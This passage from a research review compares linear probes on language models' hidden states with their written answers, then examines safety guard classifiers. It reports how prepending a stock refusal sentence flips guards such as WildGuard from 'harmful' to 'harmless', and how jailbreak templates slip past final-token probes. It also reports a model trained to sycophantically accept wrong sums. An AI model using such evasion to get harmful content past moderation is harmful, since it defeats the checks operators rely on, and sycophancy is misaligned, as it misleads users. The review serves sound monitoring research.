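In 2022, CCS beat the models' answers without using labels in training. Moving the cutoff closed 4.4 of the 8.4 points between the plain answers and CCS, so about half the gap came from where the cutoff was set. CCS also doesn't determine which side of its boundary means "Yes". Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice scored better on the test set, so the evaluation used labels for that decision.

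They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was an early sign that a misleading context can change a model's output more than it changes the information a probe reads.

### Models trained to err on cue

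Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a cleaner test using models with a known reason to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, when an addition prompt contained "Bob", the model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

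The researchers trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to read either. On Bob prompts, where the two differ, probes on the middle layers mostly kept giving the correct answer even though the model's output was wrong. Probes on later layers behaved less predictably, which would fit a model that represents the truth and the answer it is about to give along separate directions.

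To measure the effect, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovers:

recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob prompts with Bob's labels, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on Alice prompts with the correct labels. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When it was trained only on easy Alice questions and tested on hard Bob questions, it recovered 75%, which corresponds to an AUROC of just under 0.8, given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54% in the same test, and only 15% when it was trained on all the prompts, which is how its designers intended it to be used.

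These models contain the correct answer because their fine-tuning rewarded it on Alice prompts, so the experiment shows that a probe can find an answer that is known to be there. If a model errs because it never learned the answer, there may be nothing for a probe to find.

### Signs of error in ordinary answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied ordinary errors rather than planted ones. They let four models freely answer questions from ten datasets, then trained probes to predict from the models' hidden states whether each answer was right. How well the probes worked depended heavily on which word they read. In a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, they worked best at the word "Hartford" rather than at the end of the sentence.

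On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral 7B's internal representations had an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer word and 0.71 at the last word, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's advantage over output probabilities was smaller (0.83 versus 0.79). Orgad and colleagues also found questions for which the probe could distinguish the correct answer from incorrect ones, even though the model kept generating an incorrect one.

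Taken together, these experiments suggest an argument with three premises:

1. A probe on the model's hidden states recovers the correct answer.
2. What the probe recovers is the model's own knowledge.
3. The model's output fails to report it.

If all the premises hold, the model contains knowledge that its output does not express. Critics had begun to question the argument by 2023, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt each one.

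### Whether the probe recovers the answer

A probe that detects errors on one task may fail on another. Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, but otherwise did no better than output probabilities. They concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. A high score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects a general signal for correct answers.

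A probe can also recover information that is closely related to the answer but doesn't help with the answer itself. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a mistake in one of the model's earlier replies, which gave 1,400 conversations with and without mistakes. They tested four models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Probes distinguished conversations with mistakes from those without at an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 when the type of mistake was absent from the probe's training.

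The same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether a planted mistake would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Replacing the planted value cut the share of conversations that the probe flagged from nearly all to about a third, but the final answers did not improve correspondingly. The probes evidently detect something about the state of the conversation, and the wrong answers seem to have other causes.

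Goel and colleagues stress that none of the models without extended reasoning hedged in any of their 258 conversations each. This result is hard to interpret because those models solved only 23 to 31% of the problems even without a planted mistake, and because the researchers asked them for a confidence score, which is different from asking whether an earlier step was wrong.

### Whether it is the model's own knowledge

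The CCS loss has no term for truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a critique from 2023, shows that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss as well as knowledge does. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentions a city, and do the reverse for all other questions. Both terms of the loss would be zero, although the probe would have learned nothing about which answers are true. A linear probe can do this only if the hidden states represent the feature in a suitable form. In practice, CCS tends to find the most prominent suitable feature, which can change with the wording of the prompt.

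*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is the final word. The next most prominent difference may not be knowledge, so the paper proposes a different normalisation to remove differences unrelated to knowledge.

Probes trained on labels avoid this ambiguity but may still track something other than truth. A model might state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training data. The same association helps it make correct statements about Obama's career. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked whether hidden states can distinguish such errors from the correct statements.

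Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers by how much each one depended on the subject of the question. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far the next-word probabilities shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. For Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods identified unassociated errors with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.48 to 0.69. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether the resulting statement is true.

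Pooled scores can hide this weakness. Only 1,406 of the 8,787 errors by Llama 3 8B were associated. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.6 on those and 0.9 on the rest, its AUROC on all errors would still be 0.85, which looks like good evidence that the model encodes whether its answers are wrong. Associated errors, the harder ones to detect, are also more common for popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular, while unassociated errors made up 34% and 94%.

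Some of this resemblance is inevitable because the sorting rule selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance when they disturbed the hidden states directly. They also fine-tuned models to refuse instead of making an error. The models refused in 82% of unassociated cases but only 33% of associated ones, so the difficulty isn't limited to one kind of probe.

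A probe may correctly flag an error without drawing on knowledge about the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked the flow of information from the key words of a question in 12 models. The probe's judgement changed for some answers but hardly changed for others, even when the researchers deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. In those cases the probe must rely on something in the answer, perhaps how natural it looks. Such cases were more common with obscure subjects, where the models knew least.

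A different problem arises when researchers invent the labelling convention. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled requests to AI agents on three points: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes anything in the world. They trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920. To get written answers, they gave each model the definitions and four examples. The table shows how often each method got all three labels right with Llama 3.1 8B.

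| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0 |
| Text-only classifier on words and character sequences | 86.0 |
| Written answer | 68.0 |

The probe alone was right on 29.6% of the requests, and the written answer alone on 3.6%. Unreported knowledge may not explain most of this 26-point gap, because a text-only classifier with no access to the model gained 18 of those points from the same labels. Some of the labels reflect rules that a model could not have learned in advance. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plainly wants to book one. The prompt includes this rule, but the probe had 400 times as many examples of how the researchers applied their definitions.

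Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading words. The probe got all three labels right on 60.5% of them, compared with 38.6% for the best text-only classifier, so the hidden states contain more information than keywords alone. This comparison does not include the model's written answers, so it does not measure a gap between the probe and the model's output. The researchers caution that their probes and prompts had different access to the model, and that other prompts or training might get the model to write the same labels.

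### Whether the output fails to report it

Among the 2026 measurements, Ding and Zhang's causal questions show the largest gap between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of models' answers. A typical item describes a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and a matching item reverses cause and effect in the question. Probes were about 97% accurate on these causal questions, but eight models' yes-or-no answers to 80 such items were only 35.0 to 52.5% accurate. Increasing model size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters did not close the gap.

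The form of the question affected accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B scored 26% when it had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether one thing caused another. It scored 99% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model could therefore express the answer in its output, but the yes-or-no format usually failed to elicit it.

Ding and Zhang's own stricter test also casts doubt on the gap. In the main test, the correct label partly follows the format of the question, so they built six sets of controlled items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On Qwen2.5 14B, both the probe and the yes-or-no answers were right on every item, so there was no gap. When they left two of the sets out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model's answers stayed at 100%.

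In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) found gaps in models that read images of documents, then tested whether fine-tuning removes them. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL 32B. The last column shows the gap after they fine-tuned all the layers of its language model.

| Task | Written answer | Best probe | Gap | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
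| Colours and shapes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 24.8 | 4.3 |
| Spelling of a word | 54.4 | 79.8 | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| Parts of a page | 66.5 | 92.9 | 26.4 | 9.5 |
| Charts | 63.3 | 70.5 | 7.1 | 5.6 |

The gaps before fine-tuning are probably larger than usual. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only the items that a smaller model from the same family had answered wrongly, discarding the other 78%. The larger model likely shares some of the smaller one's weaknesses, so this selection lowers the score of its written answers in particular.

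The gaps that remain after fine-tuning go against the pattern in Jiao and Anderson's guards, where training on the same labels left no gap between the guard and a linear probe. The training may have been too short, since it comes to fewer than 500 weight updates at the stated batch size. The choice of layers also mattered. Fine-tuning the middle layers and then the lower ones reduced the gap for colours and shapes to 2.5 points, and the opposite order reduced the gap for parts of a page to 5.0 points. So a written answer can lag behind a probe even after training on the task, but some of that lag depends on how developers train the model.

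A study of spoken emphasis found a smaller gap, with better controls. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used audiobook recordings to label each word as not emphasised, emphasised or strongly emphasised. They asked Qwen3.8 27B to predict the labels from the text alone, and trained a linear probe on the same model.

| Method | Accuracy |
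|---|---|
| Probe on the best layer | 66.7 |
| Probe on the embedding layer, which has no context | 62.9 |
| Each word's most common label | 62.0 |
| Written answer, 500 examples | 62.0 |
| Written answer, no examples | 58.6 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that the probe's many training labels do not make the comparison unfair. They see the probe as a measuring instrument, and say the right control for what it learns by itself is the same probe on the embedding layer. This control shows that the deeper layers contain information about context, which adds about 4 points to the probe's score, but not that the model has a correct answer it fails to give. Two people reading the same text aloud agree on only 63.8% of the labels, so a probe partly learns how audiobook readers tend to speak.

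The researchers ruled out a misplaced cutoff, since recalibrating the model's answers raised accuracy only to 62.3%. On words that are emphasised in some sentences but not others, the written answers had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the best-layer probe and 0.52 for the embedding-layer probe. The answers therefore contained well over half of the contextual information that the best-layer probe found. The researchers favour the explanation that the model judges emphasis by a sentence's meaning, while the labels reflect how one reader voiced it. A similar mismatch arises when a guard's policy differs from the benchmark's. A fine-tuned BERT, a far smaller model, reached 68.5%, so a model trained on the labels can match or beat the probe.

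The reported gap is much wider for Qwen2-Audio, which takes the recording as input. The figures are 74.4% for a probe and 39.2% for the written answer. But the probe used the base model and the written answer came from the instruction-tuned version, so the two figures come from different weights. When the tuned version could answer freely, it mostly repeated the words without labelling them. Because it couldn't follow the instructions, its written answers are poor evidence of whether it withholds what it knows.

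Training can also cause a model to leave out information it could report. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for checking one-digit sums correctly, but also for agreeing with the user. After ordinary training, it accepted 47.9% of wrong sums, about the same as before training. In another version, each training prompt also described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After this training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums when the prompt described a strict evaluator. The improvement was unreliable, since three of the nine training runs still produced sycophantic models, but it shows that a model can often do a task correctly even when it has been trained to get it wrong.

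### How a guard differs

A guard's training doesn't reward concealment, because the guard incurs a loss when it writes "safe" for a request labelled harmful. Labelling errors are an exception, since a guard can learn to repeat them. The human simulator is a danger in a different setting, where training favours answers that look right to people over answers that are right. Harris and colleagues' model, for example, gained reward by agreeing with mistakes. If a guard's hidden states separate harmful requests from harmless ones better than its verdicts do, the likelier explanations are a badly placed cutoff, too little training or a difference in policy.

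A guard's labels also depend on a policy, whereas whether the diamond is on the pedestal is a fact independent of anyone's beliefs. Whether a question about drug doses is unsafe, for example, depends on the operator's rules. The operator wants roughly the label a careful reviewer would give under those rules, so the human simulator, which is a failure in the vault example, is close to the goal for a guard. The dependence on policy also makes it unclear what "the model's own knowledge" would mean. A strict policy and a lenient one each give every request exactly one of two labels, so both can bring the CCS loss to zero, and CCS cannot distinguish between them.

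Finally, people can check most of a guard's cases. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with questions that no human could label reliably, so developers could not simply train on the right answers. For ordinary prompts and responses, developers can collect labels, move the cutoff and fine-tune the guard, and then test whether a probe still does better. The labelling problem still applies to material that reviewers struggle to judge, such as long agent logs or specialised technical requests. If reviewers consistently mislabel such cases, a probe trained on their labels can learn the same mistakes as the guard, and agreement between the two is then no evidence that the verdict is right.

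## What fine-tuning changes in the representation and in the verdict

A guard's backbone already separates many harmful requests from harmless ones before fine-tuning, which teaches the model to write "safe" or "unsafe". Fine-tuning could do this by linking a feature the backbone already computes to the verdict words. It could also sharpen that feature, moving harmful and harmless text further apart in the hidden states. A worse possibility is cue learning, in which fine-tuning links the verdict words to a surface cue that happens to correlate with the training labels.

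All three could be true of the same guard on different kinds of content. But cue learning is the most likely to cause underuse, because the guard can then misjudge harmful text even though its hidden states still encode the harm.

### Three accounts and four measurements

Telling the accounts apart requires four scores on the same items: a probe's score and the written verdict's score before fine-tuning, P(backbone) and V(backbone), and the same two scores after fine-tuning, P(guard) and V(guard). V(backbone) comes from asking the backbone for a verdict, and it can be low for reasons unrelated to harm, such as the malformed output of untuned Llama 2 7B.

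If fine-tuning only links existing features to the verdict, the probe's score stays the same and the verdict's score rises towards it. V(guard) should not end up far above P(backbone), because the guard's features are no better than the backbone's. If fine-tuning sharpens the features, the probe's score rises as well, and V(guard) can exceed P(backbone).

Cue learning and linking look the same on an ordinary test set, because the cue predicts the labels there as well as it did in training. Telling them apart requires a second test set in which the cue predicts the wrong label. If the model has learned the cue, its verdict should score far worse on this second set. A probe can still do well, provided the cue did not predict the labels in the probe's training examples. The numbers below are invented.

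| Account | Test set | P(backbone) | V(backbone) | P(guard) | V(guard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | ordinary | 84 | 62 | 84 | 83 |
| Linking | misleading cue | 78 | 58 | 78 | 77 |
| Sharpening | ordinary | 84 | 62 | 91 | 90 |
| Sharpening | misleading cue | 78 | 58 | 86 | 85 |
| Cue learning | ordinary | 84 | 62 | 84 | 84 |
| Cue learning | misleading cue | 78 | 58 | 78 | 40 |

Only cue learning explains why the large internal–output gap, 38 points here, appears only on the second test set. Too little training would also leave a gap, because the link between representation and verdict would be incomplete, but that gap should appear on both test sets.

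Three of the four scores on ordinary data come from Jiao and Anderson's agent guards. The probe's score rose with fine-tuning and the verdict kept pace with it, which looks like sharpening. However, averaging several single-layer probes on the backbones without fine-tuning gave about the same gain, so fine-tuning may only have gathered in one place information that was already spread across the layers. Results from Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers also support linking, since retraining only the last layer of a chat model worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model.

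### Hidden states before and after instruction tuning

There is more evidence about instruction tuning, the general training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. It usually includes examples of refusing harmful requests, though it isn't guard training. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used WildGuardMix to train MLPM, their multi-layer prototype classifier, on four pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. The table compares F1 on the WildGuardMix test set with the average F1 on the seven other benchmarks.

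| Model | WildGuardMix, pretrained | WildGuardMix, tuned | Other seven, pretrained | Other seven, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 82.6 | 88.0 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.4 | 87.6 | 76.8 | 87.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 84.7 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.3 | 86.2 | 81.3 | 85.9 |

Instruction tuning adds 1 to 5 points on the familiar data and 5 to 11 points elsewhere. A pretrained model's hidden states therefore support a reasonable classifier for prompts like those it was trained on, but that classifier is less accurate on other collections. Instruction tuning sharpens the representation by making one boundary fit more kinds of text. For OLMo 2, nearly all of the gain came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages added about half a point to the average over all eight benchmarks.

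F1 probably exaggerates the improvement. The classifiers on pretrained models also flagged 2 to 7% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with about 1% for the tuned models, so part of their lower F1 comes from a badly placed cutoff. On XSTest, the Llama classifier's F1 rose from 76.3 to 97.4. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports AUROC, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on a cutoff, on the same benchmark. Separate probes for pretrained and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.908 and 0.948. Those probes were trained on other XSTest prompts, which makes their task easier, but the gain of 0.04 is still much smaller than the 21-point gain in F1. Across all eight tuned models in that study, the gain in AUROC ranged from 0.003 to 0.052.

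Sharpening also shows up in probes that separate true from false statements. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, post-training lowered the probe's error on OLMo 3 at every number of training labels, so it did more than reduce how many labels the probe needed. But pretraining mattered more. With a million labels, the error on the 7B model fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model.

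### Rankings that survive an update and cutoffs that fail

A researcher can also test whether fine-tuning changed the representation of harm by training a probe on the original model and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning rebuilt the representation, the probe should fail.

Fine-tuning barely changed how well existing probes separated safe prompts from unsafe ones, although it did change the underlying representation. *Linear Probes Transfer* applied probes from four base models to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, while the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. The turn may have had little effect on AUROC because movement perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't change its score. The turn also seems to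 have little to do with safety, because directions built from unrelated labels turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models.

The cutoff is much more fragile. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model and changed nothing else. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The worst case was replacing pretrained Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by only 0.006.

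A uniform shift in the scores is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a cutoff of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update then adds 1.3 to every prompt's score. The ranking of prompts doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, but the same cutoff now flags about 15% of harmless prompts. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. When Shire and Kim allowed for both the shift and the change in spread, they matched the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons.

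Training on safety data moved the scores furthest. Mistral 7B's false alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.4 times its target after 100 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions, and 10.5 times its target after 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The safety data evidently pushed harmless prompts as well as harmful ones towards the harmful side of the old boundary. Guard training also uses safety data, so anyone who moves a probe from a backbone to its guard should compare AUROC or choose a new cutoff. Shire and Kim restored the intended rate by rescoring stored harmless prompts on the new model, which required no new labels.

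The same thing happens when fine-tuning damages a chat model's refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), probes from the undamaged models kept an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995 on the damaged ones. But at their old cutoffs, they classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. In the same paper, probes on base models without safety training separated the prompts nearly as well as probes on the safety-trained versions (AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976).

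Most of the separation in that test therefore existed before safety training, which is consistent with the linking account. But a classifier that only counts words reached about 0.84 on the same prompts, so much of the base models' separation may reflect vocabulary. Prompts like these are a weak test of sharpening because they leave little room for improvement.

### Whether information is readable before a model can report it

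Linking implies that information becomes readable before it becomes reportable. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, looked for this order in OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Introspection here means a model's ability to report on its own internal state.

As the model reads nine numbered sentences, the researchers add a vector to the hidden states of one sentence, without changing the text, and then ask the model which sentence was altered. A linear probe predicts the altered sentence from the hidden state at the last token, where the model's own answer is also computed. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

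After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. In the released base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the answers 89.6%. The probe became accurate before the answers did, as linking implies, and the answers improved without any fine-tuning for the task.

The early gap of 87 points is less informative than it seems. The probe learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none. The checkpoint had also seen only a tiny part of its eventual training text and might have failed almost any question. The added vector was also easy for the probe to read because it was four times as long as a typical hidden state. The probe scored 37.2% on the network before any training, so the architecture alone carries some of the signal forward.

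The gap also depends on the layer where the researchers add the vector. In the released model, adding it at layer 6 instead of layer 0 lowered the probe's score to 83.1% and the answers' score to 37.7%, widening the gap from under 10 points to 45. Rubin and colleagues did not test whether the model's answers rely on the information the probe reads.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) comes closer to the question about fine-tuning and reports all four measurements, though for recalling information from the prompt rather than for moderation. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 7B raised the probe's accuracy from 78.7% to 95.3% and cut the model's recall failures from 194 to 58 out of 400. The model's accuracy therefore rose by 34 percentage points, about twice the probe's gain. Sharpening and linking would together produce this pattern. The study compares public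 checkpoints, so it can't show which part of the training caused the changes.

Training can also make only the output worse. In the same study, the recall of a version of OLMo 3 7B fell from 59% to 51% during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with no detectable trend in the probe. A guard's verdicts might likewise become less accurate during further training, even if a probe on its hidden states works as well as before.

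Probe results after fine-tuning depend on which token the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) probed six model families for information about who wrote a text. Probes trained on the base model worked almost as well after post-training when they read the tokens of the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even newly trained probes did less well after post-training in four of the six families, on at least one collection of texts. In a guard, P(guard) could therefore fall at the verdict position while the same information remained easy to read a few tokens earlier. A researcher who probed only the verdict position would then see a small internal–output gap and might wrongly conclude that the guard had never represented the harm.

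### A refusal as a surface cue

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for cue learning in guards. They examined WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, and found 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". That label is usually correct, but a response can open with a refusal and then provide the harmful content. WildGuardMix has no example of such a response labeled "harmful", so it doesn't train a guard to use the text after the refusal.

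The researchers added three stock refusal sentences, one at a time, to the start of each of 282 harmful responses. They counted a response as flipped if at least one of the sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals.

| Guard | Flips with a refusal | Flips with a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
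| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

GuardReasoner's training data have nearly the same imbalance as WildGuard's. The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 added safe responses, which are varied and often redirect the user or explain a danger. The guards differ in other ways too, but their ordering matches what cue learning predicts. Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B, whose training data are not public, both flipped on about 6%. The smallest versions of each flipped on 18% and 9%, respectively.

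Adding a two-word fragment of a refusal flipped WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on about 5% of responses, while adding the full sentence flipped it on 21%, so the cue is more than a keyword. WildGuard also gives a separate verdict on whether the response is a refusal, and in nearly two fifths of its flips the added sentence did not change that verdict.

Feng and colleagues then repaired seven guards without changing their weights. They used examples in which the cue had flipped the verdict to find a small set of attention heads and individual neurons to switch off in each guard. These sets contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard's components. The average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 on unaltered responses fell only from 75.3 to 75.0. The repair also worked when the refusal came in the middle or at the end of the response, although the search had used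 only refusals at the start.

Disabling components of a guard model cannot give it new information about a response. If disabling them corrects a wrong verdict, the rest of the network must already have been able to detect the harm, and those components were preventing the correct verdict. Such a correction is stronger evidence of underuse than a probe's score, because the verdict itself changes.

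However, the repaired guards also flag more text in general, which by itself would make them flip less often. Their average recall on unaltered responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7% with no gain in F1, so precision must have fallen. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the published F1 and recall imply that precision fell from about 83% to 71%, so a lower cutoff might explain much of its improvement. That explanation fits Qwen3Guard 8B less well, because its flips fell from 6% to zero while its precision stayed at about 76 to 77%. Feng and colleagues do not compare their repair with a lower cutoff, and they fitted no probes, so P(guard) on the altered responses is unknown.

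### Guards after harmless fine-tuning

Operators sometimes fine-tune a guard model again, for instance to adapt it to a medical or legal service. Further training on harmless data could destroy the separation between safe and unsafe content in the hidden states, or weaken the link between that separation and the verdict words.

Research on chat models supports both possibilities. *DataShield* (2026) finds that harmful and harmless prompts stay clearly separable after harmless fine-tuning, and attributes the loss of safety to a stronger tendency to comply. *Q-realign* (2026) finds that fine-tuning markedly reduces separability. The training data differ, since *Q-realign* also varied the share of harmful examples, but the choice of measure may matter as much. *Q-realign* uses Fisher's ratio, which for scores along one direction is

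F = (μ_harm − μ_safe)² / (σ_harm² + σ_safe²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each class. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed, AUROC equals Φ(√F), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A fall in F from 9 to 4 then lowers AUROC only from 0.999 to 0.977. Separability can therefore drop by more than half on one measure and hardly at all on another.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Their separation score is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless hidden states, divided by the sum of the two classes' spreads. The table gives this score at the last layer before and after fine-tuning.

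| Guard | Refusals | Separation score | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.2 → 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.3 → 10.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.0 → 7.9 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that Granite Guardian, a guard from IBM, completely lost its representation of harm, and they suggest that guards are brittle because they concentrate safety information in a few directions. However, a distance of exactly zero between the average states for harmful and harmless prompts is suspicious, because it is an extreme result for fewer than 200 small weight updates. A numerical fault during training or measurement could also produce it.

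WildGuard's refusals nearly vanished after fine-tuning, while its separation score held steady. The distance between the classes shrank by 28%, but their spread shrank by about as much, so they overlapped no more than before. Hossain and colleagues infer that fine-tuning disrupted the step from hidden state to decision. If so, the representation is intact, and a probe could work around the damage.

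The behavioural measure is too weak to establish this. The researchers searched the guards' output for refusal phrases on 20 harmful prompts, so the fall in WildGuard's refusal rate from 35% to 5% is a change from seven prompts to one. Guards normally write labels, so few refusals would be expected, and 90% of Llama Guard's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance even before the extra fine-tuning. Training on Alpaca may simply have taught WildGuard to answer requests instead of labelling them.

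The verdict score would show what the fine-tuning damaged, because a researcher can compute it even when the guard would have written something other than a verdict. If the score still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, WildGuard would have lost only its output format or its cutoff. If the score no longer ranked them correctly but a probe at the same position still worked, the fine-tuning would have broken the link between the representation and the verdict words.

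## What is lost between the hidden state and the verdict word

If a guard's hidden states contain information that its verdict lacks, that information must be lost somewhere between the two. To affect the verdict, it has to reach the last token and line up with the direction that separates the label words, and the model then has to output one of those words. Researchers have found possible faults at each of these steps, but mostly in general chat models rather than guards.

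### Evidence that fades before the last token

A guard computes its verdict from the hidden state of a single token, so harmful content in the middle of a long prompt affects the verdict only if attention carries it to that token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied probes with the same restriction, which read the final prompt token of three chat models. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then placed unseen harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other misleading framing. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged.

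| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Same requests in templates | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

A lower cutoff would catch more of the disguised requests, but it would also flag even more XSTest prompts. Larger probes did not reliably help either. The probes compress the hidden state to 64 numbers, and increasing that to 1,024 raised detection to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo.

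Doda next applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, software could locate the original request inside the template, and the probe flagged that request in all 279. This is weak evidence that the model detected the harm and then lost it, because the probe also gave a high score somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the average peak score for those prompts was 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the final token. A probe trained only on final tokens may score mid-prompt tokens highly whatever they contain.

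A method that uses the whole sequence of hidden states gives better evidence. It reduces each token's state to 64 dimensions, z_t, and fits two hidden Markov models (statistical models of sequences), one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A new prompt's score depends on which model explains it better:

s = (1/T) · [log p_harm(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z_1, …, z_T)]

where T is the number of tokens. This method caught 90 to 95% of the jailbreaks that the probes had missed, while flagging only 6 to 15% of XSTest. Earlier tokens therefore seem to contain usable evidence that the final-token probe misses. However, every template in the test contained a harmful request, and the XSTest prompts had no template around them. A detector that reacted to the template alone would do just as well, so the test needs harmless requests in the same templates.

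Doda did not test a guard, and the failure is in a probe rather than a written verdict. Guard training directly rewards a model for carrying information about harmful content to the verdict position, while ordinary chat training rewards this only indirectly. The evidence from guards suggests little loss of this kind on ordinary text. The head that *UniGuard* added to Qwen3Guard could use every token in the last layer but still scored slightly below the written label.

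### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Information about harm can also reach the end of the prompt without determining what the model writes. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) examines harmful prompts that chat models answered and harmless prompts that they refused. It compares hidden states at the last token of the request with those after the template tokens that follow.

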